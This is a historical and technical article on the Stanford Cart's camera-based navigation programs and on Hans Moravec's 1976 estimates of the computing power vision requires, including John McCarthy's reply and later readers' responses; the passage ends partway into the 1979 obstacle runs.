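# Robot vision experiments and Hans Moravec's estimates of the computing power perception needs

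## The Stanford Cart and its first vision programs

Hans Moravec, an Austrian-Canadian roboticist, spent the 1970s at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory programming a computer to drive the Stanford Cart using pictures from its television camera. The Cart was an electric vehicle about the size of a card table that carried motors, batteries and radio equipment. The computer stayed indoors, received the pictures by radio and radioed commands back to the motors. Moravec finished his doctorate on the Cart in 1980 and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he continued building mobile robots. He also estimated how much computing vision requires and used those estimates to work out how much computing a whole brain does.

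Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that simple stereo vision work in the early 1970s had shown him that the laboratory's mainframe was "hugely insufficient" to do even that in real time, let alone the work of a nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory, thought the computers were adequate but the necessary ideas were missing. McCarthy (1974), in *Computer Controlled Cars*, proposed an automatic chauffeur that would drive on ordinary roads by camera, and judged that "present computers seem to be fast enough" for it. (The file is dated 1974, but the text looks a few years older.) He thought a computer comparable to the laboratory's would be enough once engineers had made it small enough for a car, and that writing the programs would take longest.

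The Cart should have been a good test of who was right, but for its first decade it was a poor one because so many of its problems had nothing to do with computers or ideas.

### Pictures as numbers, distance as shift

A television picture enters a computer as a grid of numbers. A circuit samples the camera's signal at regular points, called pixels (short for "picture elements"), and records the brightness at each one. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) worked with grids of about 256 rows by 256 columns, or some 65,000 numbers a picture, with up to 64 shades of grey. The numbers record only brightness, so a program has to calculate everything else, such as whether an object is a chair or how many metres away it is.

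How long the arithmetic takes depends on the computer's speed, which can be roughly measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The laboratory's main computer in these years was a PDP-10, a room-sized machine from the Digital Equipment Corporation. *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a history by the laboratory's former executive officer, puts the PDP-10's KA-10 processor at about 0.65 MIPS and the later KL-10 at about 2.5. At 0.65 MIPS, a program that spends ten instructions on every pixel needs a second to process one picture.

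Even that assumes that the program had the machine to itself, but the PDP-10 ran under timesharing, switching rapidly among many users' jobs and giving each a slice of its time. Schmidt (1971), in *A Study of the Real-Time Control of a Computer-Driven Vehicle*, the first thesis about driving the Cart by computer, planned for "an unspecified fraction" of the processor's cycles. A program could in principle fill 76,000 words of memory, but one that did so got such poor service from the timesharing system that Schmidt made small programs a design goal. A long delay could therefore come from heavy computing or from other users' jobs.

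Distance is especially hard to extract from a single picture, because a small box nearby and a large one far away can cover exactly the same pixels. The usual solution, called stereo ranging, is to take a second picture from a different place. Near things shift more between the two pictures than far things do, and a program can calculate distance from the shift. For two cameras side by side, the shift on the sensor equals the focal length of the lens times the separation of the cameras, divided by the distance, so an object twice as far away shifts half as much.

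Schmidt used an example to show how inaccurate stereo vision could be at a distance. Two cameras with 12.5 mm lenses are placed 1 metre apart and view a house 100 metres away. The house's position shifts between the two images by 12.5 × 1/100 = 0.125 mm, about the spacing of one pixel. An error of one pixel could therefore put the house anywhere from 50 metres away to infinitely far. At 10 metres the shift is ten pixels, and the same error would put the house between about 9 and 11 metres away.

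The final division takes very little computing time compared with finding the same point of the world in both pictures. If a program compares a patch of 6 by 6 pixels from one picture with every position in the other, it makes more than two million pixel comparisons. At one instruction per comparison, which is a generous assumption, the KA-10 would need over three seconds to match one point, and a vehicle steering between obstacles needs to match many.

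### From lunar rover to line follower

The Cart began as a way to study how someone on Earth might drive a vehicle on the Moon. James Adams, a graduate student in mechanical engineering at Stanford, built it in 1960 and 1961 as part of research for NASA. It had four small bicycle wheels, a car battery, a television camera and a long cable running to a control console. A loop of magnetic tape delayed the steering commands by about two and a half seconds, the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. According to Earnest, Adams found that with this delay nobody could steer the Cart reliably above about 0.2 miles per hour, because operators over-steered. Another student, Paul Braisted, then added an analogue computer that put a bright dot on the operator's screen where the Cart would be when the current command took effect. This raised the usable speed to 5 miles per hour.

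After that the Cart sat idle until 1966, when Earnest found it and acquired it for the AI laboratory. Its radio links and other electronics had vanished, so he recruited Rodney Schmidt, an electrical engineering student and radio amateur, to replace them. Schmidt built a control link from a model aeroplane controller and a receiver from a television set. The television transmitter took him 18 months of adjusting tiny capacitors and half-centimetre turns of wire. The steering was also a problem because all four wheels could swivel through two full turns. Moravec later explained that, with this range, a 5% jitter in the radio pulse swung them by 30 degrees. Schmidt fixed the rear wheels in place and limited the travel of the front ones.

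His program then drove the Cart along a white line at about 0.8 miles per hour, taking a picture once a second. For each picture, it predicted the line's position from the Cart's speed and steering angle. It searched only a band around that position, four times as wide as its last error, for a bright stripe on each of two horizontal cuts across the picture. It then checked a few pixels between the two bright spots to make sure they belonged to the same line. The steering command was a weighted sum of the Cart's sideways offset and its angle to the line. The program then compared its prediction with the observed position and adjusted its estimates of how far the camera and steering were misaligned.

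Moravec wrote that this simple program "taxed" the PDP-6, the PDP-10's predecessor. Schmidt reported that it needed about 100 milliseconds of work each second, and he concluded that keeping a car in its lane would take only a small fraction of a computer's capability. The two statements are consistent because the program needed little computing while it could ignore nearly all of the picture, but much more when it lost the line. It then had to try the possible combinations of brightness setting and screen position one after another, and a full search took about 10 seconds, too long even for such a slow vehicle. Schmidt queued up steering commands from the predictions, which kept the Cart rolling for a few seconds while the search went on.

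Accounts differ on how well the line-following program worked. Moravec wrote in his thesis that it worked "occasionally", while *Stanford Cart*, a later Carnegie Mellon web page, describes the Cart as following smudgy lines "quite reliably". Schmidt's own performance runs can't resolve the disagreement, because they came from a simulation that left out the picture analysis.

Schmidt also tried a more ambitious program to recognise places such as road junctions. It divided a picture into regions of similar brightness and matched their outlines against a stored scene. He trimmed the program until it ran fast enough for a moving vehicle, but reported that it was then too unreliable to use. A more dependable version would have been too slow on his computer. He left out depth because he had no practical way to measure it and "not enough time to process it if I did".

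Schmidt, the first person to drive the Cart by computer, thought that driving would take more than a faster computer. He gave the example of a driver who rounds a bend and finds a large box in the road. Whether to swerve depends on whether the box is empty, which a human driver can judge instantly from how it moves in the wind. Schmidt wrote that avoiding such accidents would take computer capability close to that of the human brain and much of a person's common sense, and he expected neither soon. He therefore disagreed with McCarthy about cars, but he did not fully share Moravec's view either.

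### Baumgart's model of the world

Bruce Baumgart, another student at the laboratory, was thinking about the Cart before Schmidt finished. His *Cart Vision Project Proposal* (1969), a letter to McCarthy, answered a complaint that the project was making no visible progress. He replied that arguing about driving style was premature when the robot driver was "still blind". His *Robot Vehicle Vision* (1972) set out a plan, though he was "still lacking a working robot".

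The plan was to model the laboratory's surroundings "to death" in the computer, by hand. In each cycle, a program would take a picture, predict from the model what should be in it, search for those things, and calculate the camera's position from where they appeared. The Cart would then roll blindly for 1 to 20 feet. Baumgart was reluctant to fit an odometer or a compass because he regarded the Cart as a problem in visual perception, and these instruments would let it navigate without vision.

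He was limited more by the computer's memory than by its speed. The programs and data for vision and control together were larger than the machine's core memory. After trying several workarounds, he split the work into separate programs that ran one after another and passed their results through the disk.

Baumgart had also replaced the radio link's inaccurate analogue controls, built by Schmidt, with a digital system, his first attempt at such a design. About one time in three, the Cart moved in the opposite direction to the one commanded. Baumgart thought this unimportant, Moravec explained in a 1974 chronology later printed in his thesis, because the visual reasoning, once it worked, would detect a failed command and send it again. Meanwhile the old electronics had gone missing, so nobody could undo the change. By Moravec's account, Baumgart gave up serious work on the Cart because his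 plan was too large. The vehicle would be useful only when the scheme was almost complete, and he came to see that he could not get that far in a reasonable number of years. Other students whom the laboratory steered towards the Cart saw the state of the project within a year and left. Baumgart did well with the graphics half of his scheme.

This is an unkind account of Baumgart by his successor, but Baumgart reprinted it on the *Hardware* page of SailDart, an online archive of the laboratory's records, and called it "insightful". He complained there instead about Earnest's history of the Cart, which leaves him out.

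### The crash and the transmitter

Moravec had built small robots since elementary school and came to Stanford at the start of the 1970s specifically to work with the Cart. He knew it existed but not what condition it was in. The laboratory let him choose his topic and gave him very little money for equipment. He teamed up with Lynn Quam, who had done stereo mapping from Mariner 6 and 7 pictures of Mars and was interested in the Cart as a stand-in for a Mars rover. Quam was to do the vision. Moravec rebuilt the control link until it worked and wrote routines to turn an instruction such as "a metre forward and half a metre to the right" into motor signals.

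He was proud of the result and often drove the Cart by remote control from his office, down the delivery ramps and onto the grass. In the summer of 1973 he did this for visitors to an AI conference. Soon afterwards, in October according to Earnest, he misjudged the edge of a ramp by a few centimetres and the Cart fell on its side, spilling battery acid into its electronics.

The control link took less than a month to repair, but the television transmitter took nine months, or six according to the chronology Moravec wrote at the time, which he may have finished before the work was done. After failing to repair Schmidt's transmitter, he built and rebuilt a new one from the old parts and an amplifier module designed for a different kind of signal. Ordinary television sets could show its picture, but it was too distorted for the laboratory's digitiser, the circuit that turned the picture into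 numbers.

Moravec asked SRI, a research institute near Stanford, for the video link from its retired robot Shakey, and SRI refused. The best commercial offer for a new transmitter was $4,000, about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on Cart hardware. McCarthy agreed to buy one with money from the Defense Department's research agency if Moravec first showed that he could do vision. Moravec wrote the demonstration in a month. The program used a routine he invented, the interest operator, to pick out small, distinctive patches in one picture that it might find again. A second routine, the correlator, looked for the same patches in another picture, and the program roughly estimated distance from how far they had shifted. The laboratory then ordered the transmitter.

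### The horizon tracker

By then Quam had moved on, leaving Moravec with both halves of the job. His first driving program kept the Cart on a straight course down a road by tracking points on the distant horizon. Points that far away hardly shift in the image when the Cart rolls forward, but they slide sideways when it turns. The program could therefore treat any sideways drift as an error in heading and correct it without calculating distances.

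The Cart moved in lurches, stopping between them while the computer worked. Each lurch took at most 15 seconds on the KA-10. The program moved the Cart as little as a quarter of a metre at a time when it detected wandering, and kept doubling the distance, up to many metres, when all was well. It also recorded how the Cart responded to each command and used the record to plan the next one. Moravec called the program reliable and fun to watch, except when the control link failed. The link used the citizens' band, which was filling with chatter because of a craze for two-way radio, and its 100-milliwatt signal was too weak to get through. He raised the power to 5 watts and tested the repair by writing an improved tracker, which had a faster correlator that searched from coarse to fine.

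Moravec made vision feasible on this machine by searching pictures from coarse to fine. *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1977) described routines that worked on shrunken copies of a picture, each made by adding neighbouring pixels together. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter as many pixels to search. A program can find roughly where a feature is in a tiny copy and then look only near that spot in a larger one.

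### Stereo from the Cart's own motion

To avoid obstacles, the Cart had to know how far away they were. Moravec planned to use the Cart's own movement to get the second viewpoint that stereo vision requires. The Cart would take a picture, roll forward and take another, and the program would track many features, near and far, from one picture to the next. But the stereo formula requires the separation between the two viewpoints, and the Cart could not measure how far or in what direction it had moved. The program therefore had to solve for the movement and the distances together.

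For this he used a routine by Donald Gennery, a colleague at the laboratory, that Quam and Marsha Jo Hannah had already applied to pictures of the Moon and Mars. Moravec explained that Gennery's "camera solver" uses five or more features that appear in both pictures to work out five of the six numbers that relate one camera position to the other: two for the direction of the move and three for how the camera has turned. The sixth number, the length of the move, cannot be worked out from the pictures alone, because they would look exactly the same if the scene were twice as large and the move twice as long. It has to come from another source, and Moravec had only a very poor model of how the Cart moved.

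The program's correlator sometimes matched a feature to the wrong patch, and enough of these false matches passed the checks that the solver got a wrong answer on about 10 to 20% of steps. This error rate was too high, because a course took at least tens of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without one is about 12% at the lower rate and about 1% at the higher.

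This failure had little to do with computing speed. A faster computer might have let Moravec track more features and check them more carefully, but he solved the problem mechanically. He had noticed that the small lizards he kept in a terrarium swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, so he had the camera slide sideways on the Cart in precise steps. This gave him viewpoints a known distance apart and many more pictures to check against each other. The obstacle-avoiding runs of 1979 depended on the sliding camera. In his thesis, Moravec said he was somewhat relieved that the earlier method had failed, since otherwise a major part of his program would have been somebody else's work.

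### Where the years went

The two television transmitters took 27 months of graduate students' labour in total, and Moravec noted that the salaries for this work came to considerably more than the $4,000 price of a commercial transmitter. He blamed a lack of commitment from the senior researchers. The Cart received less support than the laboratory's Hand-Eye project, which worked on robot arms. In the 1974 chronology he wondered how many theses about arms anyone would have finished if the arm had needed massive repairs after every half hour of use and the student writing the programs had been the one making the repairs. His proposal from this period, *The Cart Project*, called the automatic car project "essentially stillborn" and asked for money from the laboratory's operating grant to revive it.

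The chronology includes grievances but nothing about the speed of the computer. It covers the years before Moravec had written any vision program for the Cart, when he had no occasion to run short of computing power. The conviction he later dated to the early 1970s rested on quite limited experience of his own.

Computing each picture took a tenth of a second when following a line, ten seconds when finding it again, and up to fifteen when keeping a heading by the horizon. No student lost a year to these delays, but they limited what students tried, as with the depth information that Schmidt left unused. The Cart's limitations also added to the computing. Because it could not report its own movements, programs had to work them out laboriously from pictures, when a sensor on a wheel could have measured them. Schmidt's steering improved greatly after he rebuilt the vehicle so that it had three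 poorly known quantities instead of seven. Moravec later wrote of the finished system that feedback on steering angle and wheel turns would have given a much more reliable estimate of where the Cart was after each move.

Shakey was better equipped than the Cart and could avoid much of the computing the Cart needed for vision. SRI developed it between 1966 and 1972, according to Stanford Magazine's *Stanford's Robotic History*. Like the Cart, it had a television camera, but it also had a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to an object fairly directly, and feelers that tripped a switch on contact. It operated in rooms with clean walls and large, simple blocks. Its programs built a map of the space and then worked mostly from the map. According to Schmidt, they seldom needed the camera, and the research was more about solving problems than perception.

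Moravec described his approach as "less hardware and more computation". He granted that rangefinders were simpler, but thought this was because they deliver only the small amount of information that undemanding tasks require. He argued that a robot servant or an automatic car would have to recognise much of what it met, and that the processing would then grow with the amount of information, whatever the sensor.

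## Moravec's 1976 estimate of the computing power vision needs

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated 12 May, estimated that it would take between 100,000 and 1.6 million PDP-10s, the type of computer his laboratory used, to do what the human visual system does. He made this estimate three years before the Cart drove its long obstacle courses in 1979. He later said the idea came from his early stereo programs, but he used no timings from the Cart in the essay and mentioned the Cart Project only in the acknowledgements.

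Moravec spent about half of the essay on a remedy, a switching network that would let thousands of cheap processors work on one problem. He expected prices to fall enough to make that many processors affordable in about ten years. He used an analogy with flight and two calculations to show why so much power would be useful.

### The analogy with flight

Moravec reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence several times by trial and error, engineers should not find it impossibly hard. Molluscs and vertebrates both include intelligent species, although their last common ancestor was something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves. As an example of a clever mollusc, he described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, and finally pulls out the cork and eats the lobster. Birds seemed to him another separate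 case, because their cleverness depends on brain regions that mammals lack. The most capable animals all had nervous systems of about 100 billion neurons. Vision that forms images took about a billion, and a bee managed with a million.

Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers learned most of their aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with, and he thought AI had not yet reached that stage. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only slow machines made them impractical. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. Faster machines would let them test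 and compare competing schemes, and would also run better compilers and mathematics programs, which would speed up later work.

The history of flight only partly supports Moravec. He gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of too little power, but Langley's unmanned steam models flew well in 1896. Langley's piloted machine of 1903 had an engine of about 50 horsepower and crashed into the Potomac on both attempts. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower. They needed an engine, but they had also worked out how to control an aeroplane in the air.

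Moravec also tried to explain why so few of his colleagues agreed with him. He wrote that early AI researchers had suspected their machines were too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would make up the difference. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, he said, but the results were "embarrassingly sparse". He blamed wishful thinking, worry about funding and some snobbery among people who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He named nobody, but in 2004 he recalled that McCarthy used to say, half in jest, that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

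The tenfold figure weakens his case, because if AI researchers had really gained several thousand times more computing power since the 1950s and had so little to show for it, a shortage of power would be an odd explanation. Moravec later gave a better account, in which computers became much cheaper while AI laboratories had less money to spend on them, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

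### Counting operators

Moravec based his first calculation on what physiologists had learned about the early stages of vision. Neurons near the retina carry out what he called simple operators, elementary computations applied across the whole picture. One example is high-pass filtering, which subtracts from each pixel the average brightness around it to bring out fine detail. Others detect edges, curvature, orientation or motion. He assumed that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as the retina, with each layer of neurons applying another operator to the previous layer's results.

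He then needed three numbers. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. He put the thickness of the visual cortex at a thousand times the depth of the neurons that apply one simple operator, which gives a thousand operators per picture. And he took the eye to process ten pictures a second. Multiplied together:

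1,000 operators × 10 pictures a second = 10,000 operators a second, each covering a million pixels

To measure the computer's speed, Moravec used a high-pass filter written in the tightest possible machine code. The KA-10 took at least 10 seconds to process a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, not counting delays from timesharing. A million-pixel picture is 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds, if the machine had room for it. The KA-10 could therefore apply 1/160 of a million-pixel operator a second, and 10,000 divided by 1/160 is 1.6 million.

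But a computer need not apply every operator to every part of every picture. Moravec allowed "an order of magnitude" for this, though he divided the figure by 16 to get 100,000.

Moravec's estimate multiplies several figures together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. The table changes one figure at a time and keeps Moravec's values for the others.

| Moravec's assumption | An alternative | PDP-10s needed, instead of 1.6 million |
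|---|---|---|
| One pixel for each optic fibre, 1 million in all | One for each light receptor, 10 million by his count | 16 million |
| 1,000 operators per picture | 100 | 160,000 |
| 10 pictures a second | 25 | 4 million |
| 10 seconds per operator for a small picture on the KA-10 | 1 second | 160,000 |
| Every operator covers the whole picture | The program skips 99% of the work | 16,000 |

Vision would need 160 PDP-10s if all the low alternatives hold, and 40 million if the two high ones hold and the program skips nothing.

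The figure of a thousand operators is the weakest of these. Moravec gave no reference for it, and his reasoning from thickness can't be right if he meant it literally, because the visual cortex is a sheet about 2 millimetres thick and a thousandth of that is narrower than the body of a single neuron. A count of neurons supports the figure better. He had said that vision takes about a billion neurons, which is a thousand for each of the million fibres. But an operator such as edge detection usually takes several neurons, so the number of operators would be lower. Moravec was also guessing that the deeper layers do the same sort of work as the retina. If recognising a chair takes a quite different kind of computation, a count of simple operators could be too high or too low.

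The KA-10's 10 seconds also look long. At the 0.65 MIPS that Earnest gave for the machine, that is about 100 instructions per pixel. A program can keep a running average by adding the pixels that enter the neighbourhood and subtracting those that leave it, which should take perhaps 10 or 20 instructions per pixel however large the neighbourhood is.

How much a program can skip depends on its task. Schmidt's line follower ran about a hundred times faster when it had a rough estimate of the line's position than when it had to search everywhere. A program that must detect anything that appears in front of it can't skip nearly as much.

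Moravec pointed out that the estimate also depends on how people use the machine. Engineers would need far fewer PDP-10s if they took them apart and rewired the components for this one job. Programmers would need 10 to 100 times more if they wrote the same operators in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language much used in AI. He saw this as a trade-off between the time spent designing a program and the time spent running it.

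### Counting changes of state

The second calculation leaves vision out and compares the whole nervous system with the KA-10. Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any device, so he borrowed one from information theory. A device that does a lot of computing changes its state in ways that are hard to predict, while a rock is perfectly predictable and computes next to nothing. If a device can move from its present state to any of N others, and reaches the i-th with probability pᵢ, the move carries this much information, in bits:

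CE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

He called this quantity compute energy. Dividing each term by the time its move takes gives compute power (CP), in bits per second. If all N states are equally likely and each move takes time t, compute power reaches its maximum, log₂ N / t.

The KA-10 executes one instruction in about a microsecond. Each instruction is one of 2⁵ kinds and uses one of 2⁴ accumulators (registers that hold the numbers being worked on) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. There are therefore 2²⁷ possible instructions, which is 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits a second. This figure is too high because many sequences of instructions produce the same result. To correct for this, Moravec assumed that the order of instructions never matters. A million instructions can run in 1,000,000! different orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.5 million, so subtracting it leaves 8.5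 million bits a second. A disk adds less than a million, so he put the limit at 10 million bits a second. One user of a timeshared machine gets about a tenth of that, and a user running interpreted programs gets perhaps 10,000 bits a second.

He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every millisecond. That comes to 40 trillion bits a second, which he called "about a million times" the power of the KA-10. His own figure of 8.5 million for the KA-10 makes the ratio closer to five million.

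The two results seem to agree, although one is for vision and the other for the whole nervous system. Applying the second method to only the billion neurons he allotted to vision gives a trillion bits a second, or about 118,000 KA-10s, which is close to the lower end of his estimate for vision. But he never explained where his figure of a thousand operators came from. If he got it from a count of neurons, the two calculations share an input, and their agreement is weaker evidence than he thought.

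Moravec also treated the brain and the KA-10 unevenly. A neuron supplies a full bit each millisecond only if it has an even chance of firing and fires independently of all the others. Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps a few times a second on average. At five times a second, the chance of firing in any given millisecond is 0.005, and Moravec's own formula gives 0.045 bits, about 22 times less. He cut the KA-10's total by more than two thirds for redundancy and made no such cut to the brain's. But he treated a neuron as a single switch, although it receives thousands of connections from other neurons, and counting those connections would give a far higher figure. He also used 40 billion neurons here after using 100 billion a few pages earlier.

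Moravec calculated that the KA-10's roughly 100,000 devices, each able to switch in 100 nanoseconds, could produce a trillion bits a second if they were rewired for each new task so that all of them worked all the time. That equals his figure for the billion neurons used in vision, and his figure for the whole brain is only 40 times higher. On these numbers, most of the millionfold gap came from using a general-purpose computer that executes one instruction at a time. Moravec said so himself, and added that his estimates could prove too pessimistic if custom circuits became cheap.

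In 2004 Moravec gave a different account of how the estimate began. He recalled first comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about a trillion operations a second, and writing this up in 1974 with a chart of falling transistor prices. He thought a million microprocessors could supply the trillion, through an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme costing a few billion dollars. This resembles the second calculation in the 1976 essay, but there he put the brain at 40 trillion bits a second and forecast a price of a million dollars after ten years. His 2004 account leaves out the operator count and dates his comparison of the retina with vision programs to the mid-1980s. He may have been thinking of an earlier draft, though the essay's chart lists under 1976 the five-dollar calculator that he remembered from 1974. His trillion does match a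 million PDP-10s at 1 MIPS each, so he may have remembered the conclusion but forgotten how he reached it.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976) replied within about two weeks, in a file dated 29 May and titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He began by saying that he doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought, without giving an argument, that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision" if somebody programmed them well enough.

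He then conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec proposed. The two men therefore disagreed less about whether to buy more computing power than about what AI was missing.

Several of McCarthy's comments concerned animals. He called it fallacious to argue for neural nets because animals have them, since evolution can't reach every design that an engineer could. He allowed that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones, which also evolved. He wanted evidence that squid and octopuses communicate with their light displays, and he called the idea of intelligent conflict between sperm whales and giant squid "far out". Moravec had written that humans are probably not the most intelligent animals individually, but McCarthy thought they probably are. He also suspected that evolution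 had spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. If so, the later steps to intelligence were comparatively quick, which would help Moravec's case, though McCarthy did not say so.

His last two points were about computing. He agreed with the general optimism but called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false". He also wanted Moravec to allow more than a factor of 16 for the operators that a program can skip. Even without that saving, he pointed out, Moravec's figures implied a quite manageable job. A thousand operators at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds for a million-pixel picture, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The new KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds. He concluded that "the brute force solution of the vision problem should be demonstrable."

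### Two days for one picture

McCarthy's argument is a good one, because a slow computer can do the same computation as a fast one if given more time. The KA-10 would have needed about 44 hours to process the picture, and the KL-10 about 9. Anyone who knew how to do vision by brute force and lacked only speed could have run the program over a weekend.

A programmer who took up the challenge would first have had to decide which operators to run. Moravec had named high-pass filtering and the detection of edges, curvature, orientation and motion, the last of which needs a second picture. At 160 seconds each, these five operators would have taken about 13 minutes to run. For the other 995, Moravec had said only that successive layers produce "increasingly abstracted representations", which nobody could turn into a program. In 1976 physiologists had worked out only the early stages of a few animals'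 visual systems. McCarthy was therefore right, at least about vision, that nobody had the brute-force solution.

Moravec's other claim, that faster machines would help researchers find the solution, holds up much better. Researchers had to find the missing operators by trial and error, and each attempt at the full computation would have taken two days. A thousand attempts would have taken the KA-10 five years, with no time left for the laboratory's other work. A single picture is also a poor test, since a program may work on one and fail on the next. Modern vision programs get their operators by adjusting them automatically over a million or more example pictures, a method neither man proposed in 1976. At 160,000 seconds a picture, one pass through a million pictures would have taken the KA-10 about 5,000 years.

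MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay on the history of AI, makes a similar case about AI in general. It argues that many of the essential ideas existed long before anybody could use them, and that with more computing power and data, researchers might have found the rest sooner, because impressive results would have shown them which directions were worth pursuing. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but it is easier to defend than the claim McCarthy called false.

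McCarthy had a weaker case when he suggested that existing machines might manage human-level vision. Ten pictures a second of a million pixels each make 10 million pixels a second. The KA-10 executed about 0.65 million instructions a second, so it could not have processed every pixel even once, let alone applied a thousand operators to each. A program would have had to ignore nearly all of each picture or work on stored pictures long afterwards. Moravec made this point in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, where he granted that the view that hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing". This argument gives only a lower limit, but it is more reliable than either of his calculations because it needs no assumptions about the cortex.

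Asked why AI had not had more computing power, Moravec (1998) said the major reason was money. He wrote that all the millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer. A minor reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others had not believed more power was necessary and had passed this attitude on to generations of students.

### The later versions

Moravec reworked the essay at least twice. In *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), he merged it with a companion piece on the future of humans and machines. He thanked McCarthy in the acknowledgements, as he had the year before, but did not mention McCarthy's comments or answer the argument about the two-day picture. He kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word. He also kept it in the companion piece, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976),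 which he first wrote two months after McCarthy's comments and revised in 1978. The numbers in both calculations stayed the same.

Some of the small changes still look like responses to McCarthy. Moravec wrote in 1976 that humans were "probably not" the most intelligent animals individually, and in 1977 he changed this to "perhaps not". McCarthy had asked whether Moravec's question about what a giant squid might be capable of was rhetorical, and Moravec added that hardly anyone had observed one. He had promised that people could match natural intelligence "in short order", and he changed this to a time span similar to that of other technological achievements. He cut the passage about scientific snobbery. He had written that far fewer PDP-10s would be enough if somebody rewired them for vision, and he now added "perhaps only one!"

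The most important addition was a paragraph about the Cart. Moravec had written his stereo program to compute only what tracking and ranging required, but it still took several minutes per picture. He often had to wait hours, while it processed tens of pictures, to tell whether a change had improved it. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, turning the hours into days or weeks. One was to take pictures much closer together than every two feet, which he wrote would have needed hardly any new programming and was almost certain to help.

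This argument is better than any in the 1976 essay because it rests on a real program and on delays Moravec experienced. It concerns the difficulty of following a few features past some obstacles, a much smaller job than seeing as a person does, and it supports the narrower claim that slow machines slow down research. McCarthy could fairly have replied that a week-long trial was still possible if Moravec was nearly certain of the outcome. Moravec eventually got his extra pictures from the sliding camera, which also increased the computing required.

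### Readers in 2025 and 2026

The essay found new readers after AI systems had improved for years by using more computing power. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) presented it as the source of what he called the "Compute Theory of Everything". Samuel Albanie, who now works on testing AI systems, wrote that he had spent months as a computer vision researcher at Oxford designing specialised systems until, in 2021, a simple one with far more computing power did better. His experience is relevant to McCarthy's challenge because the operators did eventually come from large amounts of computing.

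His summary of the essay is lively and mostly fair. His figure of ten billion operations a second for the optic nerve matches Moravec's 10,000 operators on a million pixels. But he gives only the upper figure for the gap, more than a million, and leaves out the reduction to 100,000 and the remark about rewiring. He mentions failed flapping-wing aircraft, which are not in the essay; its examples are Langley and human-powered flight. He sums up Moravec's answer as "it's the compute, stupid", but Moravec called power "an essential ingredient", which leaves room for others, and expected researchers to refine their crude methods once they had machines to run them on.

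Others learned of the essay through Albanie. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, praised Moravec's forecasts at length, but its writer had only "glanced through" the 1976 essay and relied on a 1998 paper. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post that quotes Albanie's summary, objected that enough computing is "necessary, but not sufficient" and that more of it will not cure the limits of today's language models. This objection applies more to Albanie's slogan than to Moravec's essay, and it is close to McCarthy's first comment, that there was no guarantee current ideas would be enough at any speed.

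*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) collects questions for a journalist who had secured an interview with Moravec. One question, suggested by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, was whether McCarthy had been simply wrong or "right about theory but wrong about scale". McCarthy's comments of May 1976 make the second answer the better one for vision, although he had already allowed that the shortest path might include a millionfold increase in power.

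## The Stanford Cart's obstacle runs of 1979

In the last weeks before the Stanford AI laboratory moved to new quarters in 1979, Moravec sent the Cart through courses of chairs, boxes and cardboard shapes. A computer program controlled the Cart, using only pictures from the sliding camera to find the obstacles, work out how the Cart had moved and plan a path. The program ran on the KL-10 and took 10 to 15 minutes for each lurch of a metre or less, so a 20-metre course took about five hours.

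### One lurch, step by step

Before a run, Moravec parked the Cart facing a wall with a 3-metre square of painted spots. A program compared where the spots appeared in the picture with where they would have appeared with a perfect camera, and fitted a formula that corrected later measurements for distortion from the lens and camera tube. He then drove the Cart to the start of the course by remote control and gave the program a destination relative to the Cart's position, such as 50 metres ahead and 20 to the right.

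At the start of each lurch, the camera slid from left to right along a 52 cm track. It took nine pictures, each 240 pixels high and 256 wide, from known positions 6.5 cm apart. The program chose its features in the middle picture.

A useful feature is one that a program can find again without confusing it with its neighbours. A corner works well because the brightness changes whichever way the patch moves. A patch of blank wall looks the same as the patches around it, and a patch on a straight edge can slide along the edge without changing. To measure this, the interest operator took a small window of the picture and added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each of four directions (across, down and along the two diagonals). The window's score was the smallest of the four sums.

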